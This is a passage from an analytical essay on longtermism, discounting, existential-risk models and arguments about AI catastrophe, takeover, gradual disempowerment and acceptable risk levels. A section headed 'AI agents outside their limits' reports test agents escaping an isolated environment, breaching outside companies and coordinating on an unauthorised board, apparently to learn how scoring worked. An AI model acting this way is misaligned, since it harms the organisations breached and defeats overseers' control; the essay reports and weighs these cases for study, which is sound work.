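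The fourth premise goes from what would be best to what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill compare the situation to wartime, when people accept that they may have to give up luxuries and take risks they could normally refuse. They don't think the premise justifies atrocities, partly because there is almost always another way to get a similar benefit.

Even if all four premises are true, they support less than the word "strong" may suggest. The argument is about how to spend the next dollar in a world that spends very little on these problems, and Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure it would still hold if humanity already spent a tenth of its income on them. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, another chapter of the volume, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal view. A more expansive view would call for much larger investments, and they reach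 no firm conclusion about which view is more plausible.

### Discounting

Bostrom assumed that a life counts the same whenever it happens. Many economists don't. To compare costs and benefits at different dates, they commonly use a formula that goes back to the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which a benefit counts for less only because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra pound becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, ηg is 2%, so even if δ is zero, an extra pound next year counts for about 2% less than a pound now, because the people who receive it will be slightly richer.

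Discounting by ηg makes sense when the benefit is money, because a rich person gains less from a pound than a poor person does. But a rich person's death is just as bad as a poor person's, so for lives the important term is δ, the rate of pure time preference. If δ is 1% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for 1/1.01⁵⁰⁰ of a life today, or about 0.7%. If δ is 0.1% a year, it counts for about 61%.

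Ramsey thought δ should be zero, and blamed any other rate on a "weakness of the imagination". In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley likewise assume that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. The reason is easier to see looking backwards. If δ were 1% a year, somebody in 1526 should have preferred 144 deaths in 2026 to a single death in their own time, and few people alive in 2026 would agree with that.

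One argument on the other side is democratic. People prefer benefits sooner, and a government that spends their money arguably ought to respect that. US agencies give pure time preference as part of their reason for discounting future costs and benefits, at rates between 2% and 7% a year. But the people whose lives are being discounted don't get a vote. Another argument is that a zero rate demands too much. If money invested now brings large returns to an endless line of later people, the present generation seems obliged to live on next to nothing. However, that could equally be a reason to limit how much people are morally required to give up, without counting later lives for less.

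People may also owe more to their own contemporaries than to strangers in the far future, just as they owe more to their friends. This seems plausible, but it doesn't support a constant yearly discount rate. A person born in 3500 is almost as much a stranger to people alive today as a person born in 4000, yet at 1% a year the first counts for 145 times as much as the second.

The economist Nicholas Stern gave a different reason for a positive rate in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government. He thought later people mattered just as much but might never exist, so he set δ at 0.1% a year to represent the risk of extinction, which comes to nearly 10% a century. This discount rate is in effect an expected value calculation, so it should fall if people make the world safer.

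Strong longtermism depends on a pure time preference of zero or very close to it, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest positive rate would defeat their argument. They say that nearly all moral philosophers reject a positive rate, but only 38% of economists agreed in a survey of discounting specialists. Stern's reason for discounting, the risk of extinction, also weakens the argument. If the yearly risk stays at 0.1% for ever, an endless future with a steady population has the same expected value as about 1,000 years of certain survival.

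### Thorstad's model

Critics of longtermism can dispute its ethics or its factual claims. Wilkinson argues in *How to neglect the long term* that critics who dispute the ethics, and so would reject longtermism even in a world where people had promising ways to help vast numbers of future people, have to give up other principles that seem hard to do without. He thinks the factual claims are a more promising target. Thorstad disputes them in *High risk, low reward* (2023), while granting longtermists their ethics and their use of expected value.

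He borrows a simple model from Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*. Suppose that each century humanity survives is worth v, and that the risk of extinction in every century is r. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, which is close to the estimates that Ord and other pessimists have given for this century, the entire future is worth only 4v, or four centuries of human life. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

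Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets this century's v and still has a future worth v(1 − r)/r ahead of it, which together make v/r. The gain is:

fr × v/r = fv

The gain does not depend on the risk r. With r at 20% and f at 1%, the chance of surviving the century rises from 80% to 80.2%, and the gain is 0.01v. If r were 2%, the same proportional cut would also gain 0.01v. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut prevents more of it, but a later disaster is also more likely to wipe out whatever is saved, and the two effects cancel exactly.

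This is awkward for anyone who thinks that a high risk of extinction makes prevention astronomically valuable. However, the gain can still be very large. If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.01v is equivalent to 100 million of them.

Greaves and MacAskill's AI estimate shows how much difference the model makes. They assume that a billion dollars reduces existential risk by 0.001 percentage points. At ten billion lives a century and a permanent risk of 20%, getting through this century is worth 50 billion lives, so the money saves 500,000 in expectation, or one for every $2,000. That is twice as good as bednets. Their most cautious estimate made AI safety 4,000 times as good. (A pessimist would probably expect the money to prevent more than 0.001 points, which would raise the figure again.)

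Longtermists can get the astronomical value back if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilisation passes through a "time of perils" after it invents technology that can destroy it, and is fairly safe if it gets through. Suppose the risk drops to r′ in every century after this one. Surviving this century is then worth v/r′, and the same cut gains:

fr × v/r′ = f·r·v/r′

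If r is still 20%, f is 1% and r′ is 0.01%, the gain is 0.01 × 0.2 × v/0.0001 = 20v, which is 2,000 times the gain under constant risk.

The gain also depends on how long the danger lasts. The table uses Thorstad's general formula to show the value of a 1% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century until the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
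|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.28v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 2.7v | 0.01v |

Thorstad draws a comparison with someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but a long life ahead if they survive. That person should do a great deal to get through the weekend. If the danger instead lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

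The other repairs he tries help less. With a risk of 20%, a 10% cut this century is worth 0.1v in the basic model. If each century is more valuable than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth ten times as much as this one, the cut is worth 0.5v. Even if people could cut the risk by 10% in every future century at once, that would be worth only about 0.56v.

So the case for astronomical value depends on a dangerous period that ends soon and leaves the world very safe. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect this. New technology makes the present dangerous, and later technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how wisdom could reduce the risk by that much. A world government, for instance, would have more reason to prevent extinction than any single country, because it would have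 more people to protect. But a few countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so for them unity would raise the importance of preventing extinction by a factor of 20 at most.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this spending can push existential risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about the technology itself. He adds that the result assumes societies spend their resources in the best possible way, which they are not doing now.

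In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. This may be the most important possibility for decisions about AI, because it would give this century's choices the enormous value that longtermists claim for them. But a controller strong enough to keep humanity safe for a million years might also be impossible to remove, so the safest future in the model could be a case of lock-in.

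Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that three common errors have inflated estimates of the value of preventing catastrophe, and that correcting them may threaten the case for giving it priority. One error is to confuse the risk in a single century with the total risk over all future centuries. For example, if the millionth of a percentage point in Bostrom's calculation refers to the chance of surviving the full billion years, it is much harder to achieve than it sounds. To have even that small a chance of surviving ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk in each one below about two in a million.

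### Tiny probabilities

A longtermist only has to give some probability to the idea that the time of perils will end soon. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that the risk falls to 0.01% a century after this one should value the 1% cut at about 2v, which is 200 times Thorstad's basic figure. A 1% chance that it falls to one in a million a century would bring the value back to 20v. Expected value calculations like these tend to depend on the most extreme scenario that a person can't quite rule out.

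Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if following it means giving up a sure benefit for any chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the safe option. But anyone who takes it will almost certainly let 1,000 people die and save no one. It seems at least permissible to save the 1,000, and Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

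Their first reply, which draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, is that avoiding fanaticism also has strange results. Suppose a person can save 1,000 people for certain, but can swap that for a 99.9% chance of saving 100,000, then for a slightly lower chance of saving ten million, and so on. Each swap looks worthwhile, but after enough of them the chance of saving anybody is tiny. To avoid ending up there, the person has to refuse some swap, no matter how many more people it could save or how small the drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timid", and show that it leads to extreme forms of risk aversion.

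Greaves and MacAskill also deny that the probabilities are so small. They put the chance that a billion dollars of careful spending would avert an AI catastrophe at one in 100,000 or better. Drivers wear seat belts to guard against much smaller risks, since the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million. The comparison works less well for individuals, because a donor who gives $10,000 has, on the same figures, about a one in ten billion chance of averting a catastrophe. *Longtermist Political Philosophy* (Schmidt and Barrett, 2023) likewise suggests that the case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals.

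But one in 100,000 is only the chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the size of the future this would save is also uncertain. Someone would get Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives from a one in a billion chance that humanity settles the solar system. For the billion dollars to save that future, it has to prevent a catastrophe and the settlement has to happen, and the chance of both is about one in a hundred trillion. People don't wear seat belts for chances that small, but the seat belt comparison is fair for the estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which doesn't depend on space or digital minds.

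### Not knowing what will help

The other main objection is cluelessness, the worry that nobody has any idea what their actions will do in the far future. In its simplest form, this applies to every action, since even a trip to the shops changes who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that unpredictable effects like these are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when people compare options. They say AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think the research at least as likely to backfire as to succeed.

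A person can have evidence on both sides, though, and still not know which side it favours overall. Thorstad points out that leading pessimists oppose research into deflecting asteroids, even though asteroid defence sounds safe, because miners and armies could use the same technology and might be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. AI safety has a similar difficulty. Greaves and MacAskill's list of places doing such work includes labs within Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These companies also compete to build more powerful systems, so money spent on making a system safer may also help them sell it sooner.

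People may also be missing the considerations that matter most. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who would probably have overlooked the enormous value of bringing the scientific revolution forward and might have tried to spread Christianity instead, perhaps by force. They reply that a decision can be reasonable given what someone knows, even if learning more would change their mind. To lower the estimate for AI safety spending to 0.001 lives per $100, a reader would have to assume only 10¹⁴ future lives, an AI risk of 0.001%, and a relative reduction in that risk of only 0.001% per billion dollars spent. Greaves and MacAskill think this combination is unreasonable, though they admit that others dispute it. This argument is also a weak answer to the asteroid example, because it assumes that the spending helps at least slightly, and the doubt in that example is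 whether spending helps or harms.

People who are unsure what will help the far future have a reason to pay for research, or to save money until somebody knows more. If later governments and donors would act on the findings, research could be worth a great deal even when no direct way of helping the far future looks worthwhile yet. This is one of the better arguments for research centres on existential risk.

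Christian Tarsney, Greaves's co-author on minimal and expansive longtermism, has modelled a related worry that he calls the epistemic challenge. Suppose people prevent a catastrophe this century. The benefit lasts only until a later event cancels it, such as another catastrophe that would have destroyed humanity either way, and the chance that this has already happened grows over time. Tarsney asks how quickly that chance has to grow before helping people now does more expected good. He finds that longtermist projects can still do more, but on some plausible views of the world this is largely because of tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. If so, people can't answer the epistemic challenge without taking a position on fanaticism.

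### The case from people now alive

Most governments have never tried to take the next billion years into account, and they may not need to. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, another chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending on catastrophic risk, even if future generations don't matter at all.

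"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" counts only catastrophes that kill at least five billion people, a much narrower category than global catastrophic risk usually covers. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, combining a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war to get a total of about 17%, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Since five billion is more than half of everyone alive, these estimates give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

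Shulman and Thornley then list things the US government could do, including developing vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, taking missiles off hair-trigger alert and funding AI safety research. They expect the whole set to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

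- A 0.1-point reduction saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
- The US Department of Transportation values each life saved at $7 million or more when it assesses safety rules, which makes the total $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, the highest rate the government recommends to its agencies, leaves $646 billion.
- About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

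The benefits exceed the costs even though the calculation counts only people in the United States. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5-point reduction in risk is more realistic. With that reduction, the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest number is the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. If that reduction is worth $646 billion, the programme breaks even by reducing the risk by about 0.06 points, a thirtieth of the 1.85% they estimate for the decade. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, the programme would have to remove a third of the risk to break even, which is much harder to believe. The case for the pandemic measures is better supported. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a pandemic that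 bad by 0.2 points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than these measures cost.

AI accounts for very little of the money, at most $10 billion over the decade. By the same cautious valuation, that sum would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Someone who thinks an AI disaster very unlikely could still accept the spending, provided it does more good than harm.

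Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think its argument "overshoots" as a guide for democracies. On that argument, losing all future generations would be so bad that governments should accept almost any sacrifice to make it slightly less likely. They could cut pensions and medical care, or pay residents of underground colonies to stay cut off from the world so that they could rebuild it after a disaster. Voters would soon remove a government that tried this. Shulman and Thornley think that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, and that voters would accept it.

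A calculation that counts only deaths in the next decade assigns no value to preventing an extinction in which nobody dies early, or a lock-in that kills nobody. It also gives little reason to build refuges from which a few survivors could restart civilisation, because most people now alive would not be inside them. Shulman and Thornley think governments should pay for refuges only as far as present citizens are willing to, and that longtermists should try to persuade people to pay more.

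## Why might AI decide the future, and how likely must disaster be before it demands action?

Anyone who takes Ord's 10% estimate for an AI catastrophe seriously needs an explanation of how machines could do so much damage and why people couldn't repair it afterwards.

### Price's three propositions

In 2011, in a Copenhagen taxi, Tallinn told Price that he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. When Price wrote about the conversation two years later, he still hadn't seen a strong case for quite that much pessimism. But he thought there was reason enough to worry, and he summed it up in three propositions:

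1. The level and general shape of human intelligence are products of biological constraints and accidents.
2. That intelligence is still essential to people. It more or less makes them who they are, and it accounts for their success.
3. Technology is likely to give people a way round the biological constraints, either by altering their own minds or by building machines with comparable abilities.

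Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji, which towers over everything around it. People have lived on the same peak for hundreds of generations, and its height lets them dominate the landscape. Technology might now reshape the mountain or build higher ones.

The claim about biology is the easiest to accept. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on very little energy, and evolution had to build it from what already existed. A data centre has none of these limits. Price admitted that biology might still have reached some fundamental maximum, but it clearly hadn't in arithmetic or chess, where computers have long been better than any human.

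The claim about success is weaker than it looks, because brainpower alone can't explain why people's control over their surroundings has grown enormously. By Price's own account, much of that growth is recent, while human brains have hardly changed for many thousands of years. Cultural inheritance, which Price mentioned only in passing, probably explains most of the growth, because each generation starts with the tools and knowledge of the last. A machine cleverer than any human might therefore achieve little by itself. However, developers train current AI models on a large part of everything people have written, and can run thousands of copies that work together, so these machines have a culture to draw on too.

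Price expected most resistance to the claim about technology. Some critics said that nobody had explained what intelligence is. He told them to focus on what it does, which is to let humans control their environment better than any other species can. If a machine did that better, the danger would be the same whatever anyone called it. Others said that a computer would never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime. Price asked why it would need to. He gave the example of an automated furniture factory that works out it can make far more furniture by taking over resources people need to survive. Similarly, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that AI can become very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

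Price had two more direct replies for people who thought machines would never match minds. In his "blow to the head", he argued that human intelligence comes from the "glop inside our skulls", so anyone who understood how that works would know, in principle, how to reproduce it artificially, though he allowed that understanding it might be beyond us. In his "blow from below", he asked how far AI could get towards human intelligence. If it could do what a fish does, or an early mammal, he wanted to know what biology does next that no machine could.

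That question puts the burden of proof on the sceptic without proving that there's no limit. It also assumes that machines gain abilities in the same order as evolution produced them, and they haven't. AI models can now solve hard mathematical problems, while robots still struggle with movements that a squirrel finds easy. A sceptic in 2026 can still point to things that machines do badly, but has to explain why one of those gaps would keep people safe.

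None of the propositions implies that disaster is likely. Price concluded only that he saw "no compelling grounds for confidence" that people would come through in reasonable shape.

### How AI could settle the future for good

The most familiar way AI might decide the future is by causing human extinction after people lose control of it. Almost any large goal is easier to reach if the system has more resources and nobody can switch it off. A capable enough AI system might therefore treat people as obstacles even if nobody had given it a hostile aim. In *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report in Prothom Alo, the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested that such a system could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or hack early-warning systems to start a nuclear war. He stressed that this did not apply to current systems, and thought human misuse was the bigger risk for the next year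 or two.

Russell added that people are no better able to list a superintelligent machine's methods than chimpanzees are to list ours. That may be true, but it makes the claim hard to test. Optimists in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reply that even the strongest AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, which would give the authorities a chance to stop it. Extinction is irreversible, but an attack that killed a billion people and then failed would leave survivors, who would presumably never allow such a machine again.

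In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control of the future without any machine attacking them. They argue that economies and states serve people fairly well only because they need people. People influence these systems visibly by voting and shopping, and less visibly by supplying the labour and thought that everything depends on. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on those wages, account for about 70% of spending. If AI does the work, people lose their main source of income and with it most of their say over what the economy produces. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that let AI decide. Young people stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which makes the change harder to undo.

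Governments also need people to pay taxes, and even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Taxes on AI companies could replace income tax, and automated forces could replace the police. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to oil-rich states that rely less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. Culture has a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins the communities that adopt it tends to die out with them. Such an ideology might survive if AI systems could keep spreading it.

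One institution may not be able to correct another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone a generous income. This prevents poverty, but people now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They might not notice anything wrong for a long time. If their incomes tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of what it produced would fall from nearly all to 3%. In a worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

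The loss would be hard to reverse because people would no longer have the usual means of doing so. A strike is useless if nobody needs the workers, and a revolt is close to hopeless against an automated army. Past tyrannies at least had to keep enough people alive to run them. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

These scenarios may exaggerate how much institutions depend on people being needed. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil, and it has stayed one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, also points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That is a lot to assume over several decades, since mass unemployment could lead voters to elect a government that stops the process while voting still works. The scenario is most worrying if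 people get richer throughout and have no reason to elect such a government until it's too late.

Lock-in can happen with people still in charge. Tyrannies have ended when the ruler died, officials or soldiers changed sides, a foreign army invaded or the population rebelled. AI could make all of these less likely. Better medicine might keep a ruler alive indefinitely, automated surveillance and police could replace people who might change sides, and a regime that controlled the whole world would have no foreign enemies. Values could also become permanent without a tyrant. If Europeans in 1700 had handed their government to machines that preserved the values of the time, slavery might still be legal.

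The claim that such a regime could last almost for ever is weakly supported. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI may make this the most important century in history, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his case for societies staying stable for billions of years is "pretty hand-wavy". Rulers can fall out with one another, and their machines can go wrong. A regime lasting 500 years is more plausible. It would be terrible for the people living under it, but later generations could recover.

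### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will decide the future in any of these ways. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. New AI methods can arrive suddenly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and people have to change how they work. Electricity took nearly 40 years to clearly raise productivity after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

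Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary caution about failures like this will also protect people from a runaway machine. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. A system might behave well until it had power and then turn on people, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and think other AI tools can help detect it.

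They worry more about mass surveillance, inequality and the concentration of power than about an AI takeover, though they doubt these harms would be existential. Because nobody knows which view of AI is right, they favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from harm wherever it starts. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better computer security in hospitals would help whatever AI turns out to be like. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because one leak could defeat the policy and the companies would gain too much power. They admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing models openly, might make a superintelligent system harder to control.

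Slow adoption of AI offers only limited reassurance. In their follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI before using it to cause harm. An AI system that escaped its developer's control wouldn't have to wait either.

### AI agents outside their limits

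In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorised. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which METR thought was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July. Meta also acknowledged a hack by its own AI tools, according to CBS News.

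At OpenAI and Anthropic, the tests themselves caused the harm. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's assumption that the risks would come mainly from putting AI into use, after it had proved itself in less important settings. The cases also confirm that AI agents, much like Price's furniture factory, can pursue a narrow goal by harmful means that nobody asked for, and can cooperate in large numbers while doing so.

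But OpenAI had set its agents to hack, and they hacked the wrong target. None of the reports describes an agent trying to kill anyone, and breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than causing human extinction. People also noticed and responded. According to Prothom Alo, OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August, then resumed under tighter controls. The cases make it more plausible that a stronger system with more access could do serious damage, but they don't establish how likely extinction is.

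### Are the probabilities worth anything?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for making a superintelligent system share human aims. CBS News reports that he wrote this the day after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

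Ord's 10% was for a century, or about 1% a decade if the risk is spread evenly. Hubinger's estimate is at least ten times that rate, even though it covers only extinction. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade, humanity would have about a 35% chance of surviving the century (0.9¹⁰).

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor explain that an insurer can work out the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier journeys, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules. Nobody has a record of earlier superintelligent machines or an accurate model of one, so the percentages are personal judgements, and they often differ by factors of ten or more.

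Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, where an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true chance may be zero, and that research could show this. Similarly, when astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, early in 2025, the figure reflected their uncertainty about its path, which further measurements resolved.

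The objection to precise numbers is sound, but it applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. Abbass also said that the situation was "still controllable", which is a judgement about probability without a number. The asteroid is an odd example to use to play down the risk, because when the chance of impact was 2%, astronomers didn't dismiss it as speculative but kept measuring until they knew whether the asteroid would hit.

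Some sceptics suspect a commercial motive, because Anthropic and OpenAI both expect to sell shares to the public and frightening warnings make their products look powerful. That might explain a chief executive's warning, but it's a poor explanation of why Coxon would give up his job. Although Coxon is sincere, he could still be wrong.

### The exchange in *Nature*

If nobody can measure the risk, people have to decide who must prove what. A dispute over this began in June 2023, when the journal *Nature* published an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The editorial gave two main reasons to stop. Talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which suits technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a small group of similar executives and technologists dominate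 the discussion and leaves other people out. The editorial ended by contrasting "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks.

In Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), an economics blogger complained that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed the worry about AGI risk without engaging with it. Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who was then the director of CSER, replied more fully in *Nature and the Machines* (2023). In October, *Nature* printed a short letter from them, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well*, and Price published a longer version of the argument, *Big Bang, Low Bar*.

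The title was meant as a slogan, like "correlation is not causation". The more disastrous a possible failure, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price and Connelly drew support from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that people are responsible for considering the consequences of their mistakes. Emergency rooms test many healthy people who have mild chest pain, because sending one heart attack patient home is much worse than doing an unnecessary test. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off and let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh their errors the same way everyone else does.

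Their main example was the space shuttle *Challenger*. Six months before its final launch in January 1986, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied its booster rockets, warned that the rockets' O-ring seals could fail and kill people. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and his colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous to go ahead. Their managers agreed at first, but overruled them after NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled". The seals failed and all seven crew members died.

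NASA's management had put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, a failure rate close to the engineers' estimate and more than 1,000 times management's.

Price and Connelly acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Boisjoly's team knew the boosters well, whereas nobody has built the AI system that people fear. NASA also had a procedure for hearing its engineers' concerns, although it failed. In 2023 no institution had the job of hearing such concerns about AI, so Price and Connelly thought the responsibility fell on anyone with influence over the debate, including *Nature*. Many leading AI scientists were worried, and the journal's editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger.

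Price and Connelly were right that the editorial's reasons don't affect how likely the danger is. A warning can help technology firms and still be true. The editors had a stronger case about who gets heard, and Price's slogan doesn't settle how much of a limited budget or a summit agenda should go to extinction. He and Connelly said people should work on present and future risks together, which leaves open what to do when the two compete.

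Price went further in the longer version, arguing that although there are leading experts on both sides, those who want to set the risk aside must meet a much higher standard of proof. That seems fair when the only demand is for attention. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up, some people feared that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The fear was far-fetched, but checking it took little effort. Physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and the Earth had survived. There is no comparable natural evidence about superintelligent machines.

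### One in ten million

Price and Connelly used the accident rate of commercial flights to suggest a ceiling for the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the human species. They estimated about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or one accident for every 12 million flights, which they rounded to 1 in 10 million. They called this a "very crude upper bound".

With eight billion people alive, a ceiling of 1 in 10 million on the chance of killing everyone allows 800 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is a million times that ceiling, and an estimate of 1 in 100,000 would still be 100 times the ceiling.

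But people fly again and again, while humanity can go extinct only once. The table shows how much the ceiling changes depending on which feature of flying someone chooses to match, assuming that each serious accident kills all 150 people on board.

| What the AI risk should match | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| One person's risk over a lifetime of 500 flights | 1 in 20,000 |
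| One person's risk on a single flight | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths from a year of flying worldwide | 1 in 18 million |
| Expected deaths on a single flight | 1 in 530 trillion |

Setting the limit on AI risk to match the risk of a year of flying gives a figure close to Price and Connelly's, so their ceiling is not absurd for a one-off event. It would be too loose if it applied separately to every new AI system, since a thousand systems at 1 in 10 million each would carry a total risk of about 1 in 10,000. Flying also became this safe because investigators learned from earlier crashes, and nobody could learn from an extinction. Passengers choose to fly, whereas most of the world's eight billion people have had no say in whether anyone builds AI.

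But the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. About 60 million people die every year. If AI-driven medicine saved one in 10,000 of them, it would save 6,000 lives a year, well above the 800 expected deaths. People who counted only those now alive might therefore sensibly accept a risk higher than 1 in 10 million. Counting later generations would lower the acceptable risk again, unless they shared in the benefits too.

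A single ceiling also hides the difference between a risk worth investigating and one that justifies expensive measures. Suppose a precaution would reduce the risk of extinction by a fraction f. If the risk is p and L lives are at stake, the precaution is worth taking when p × f × L is greater than its cost, measured in lives. Take L as eight billion and f as 10%:

- If the precaution costs the equivalent of 800 lives, it's worth taking when the risk is above 1 in a million.
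- If it costs the equivalent of eight million lives, perhaps because it delays new medicines, the risk has to be above 1%.

Someone who puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 should therefore support the cheap precaution and reject the expensive one, whereas Hubinger should support both. The same pattern appears in Douglas's examples, where doctors order a heart test on slight evidence because an unnecessary test does little harm, while courts demand strong evidence because a wrongful conviction does great harm. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want strong justification before governments restrict what people may build.

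The calculation assumes that the precaution reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think that limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely, which would make f negative. A higher estimate of the risk would then be a stronger reason not to take the precaution.

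## What does the duty ask of people now, and on whom does it fall?

The most obvious precaution against an AI catastrophe is to develop AI more slowly. But if advanced AI could cure diseases, some people would die during the delay who would otherwise have lived. How long a delay is justified depends heavily on whether the calculation includes people who haven't been born.

### How long is it worth waiting?

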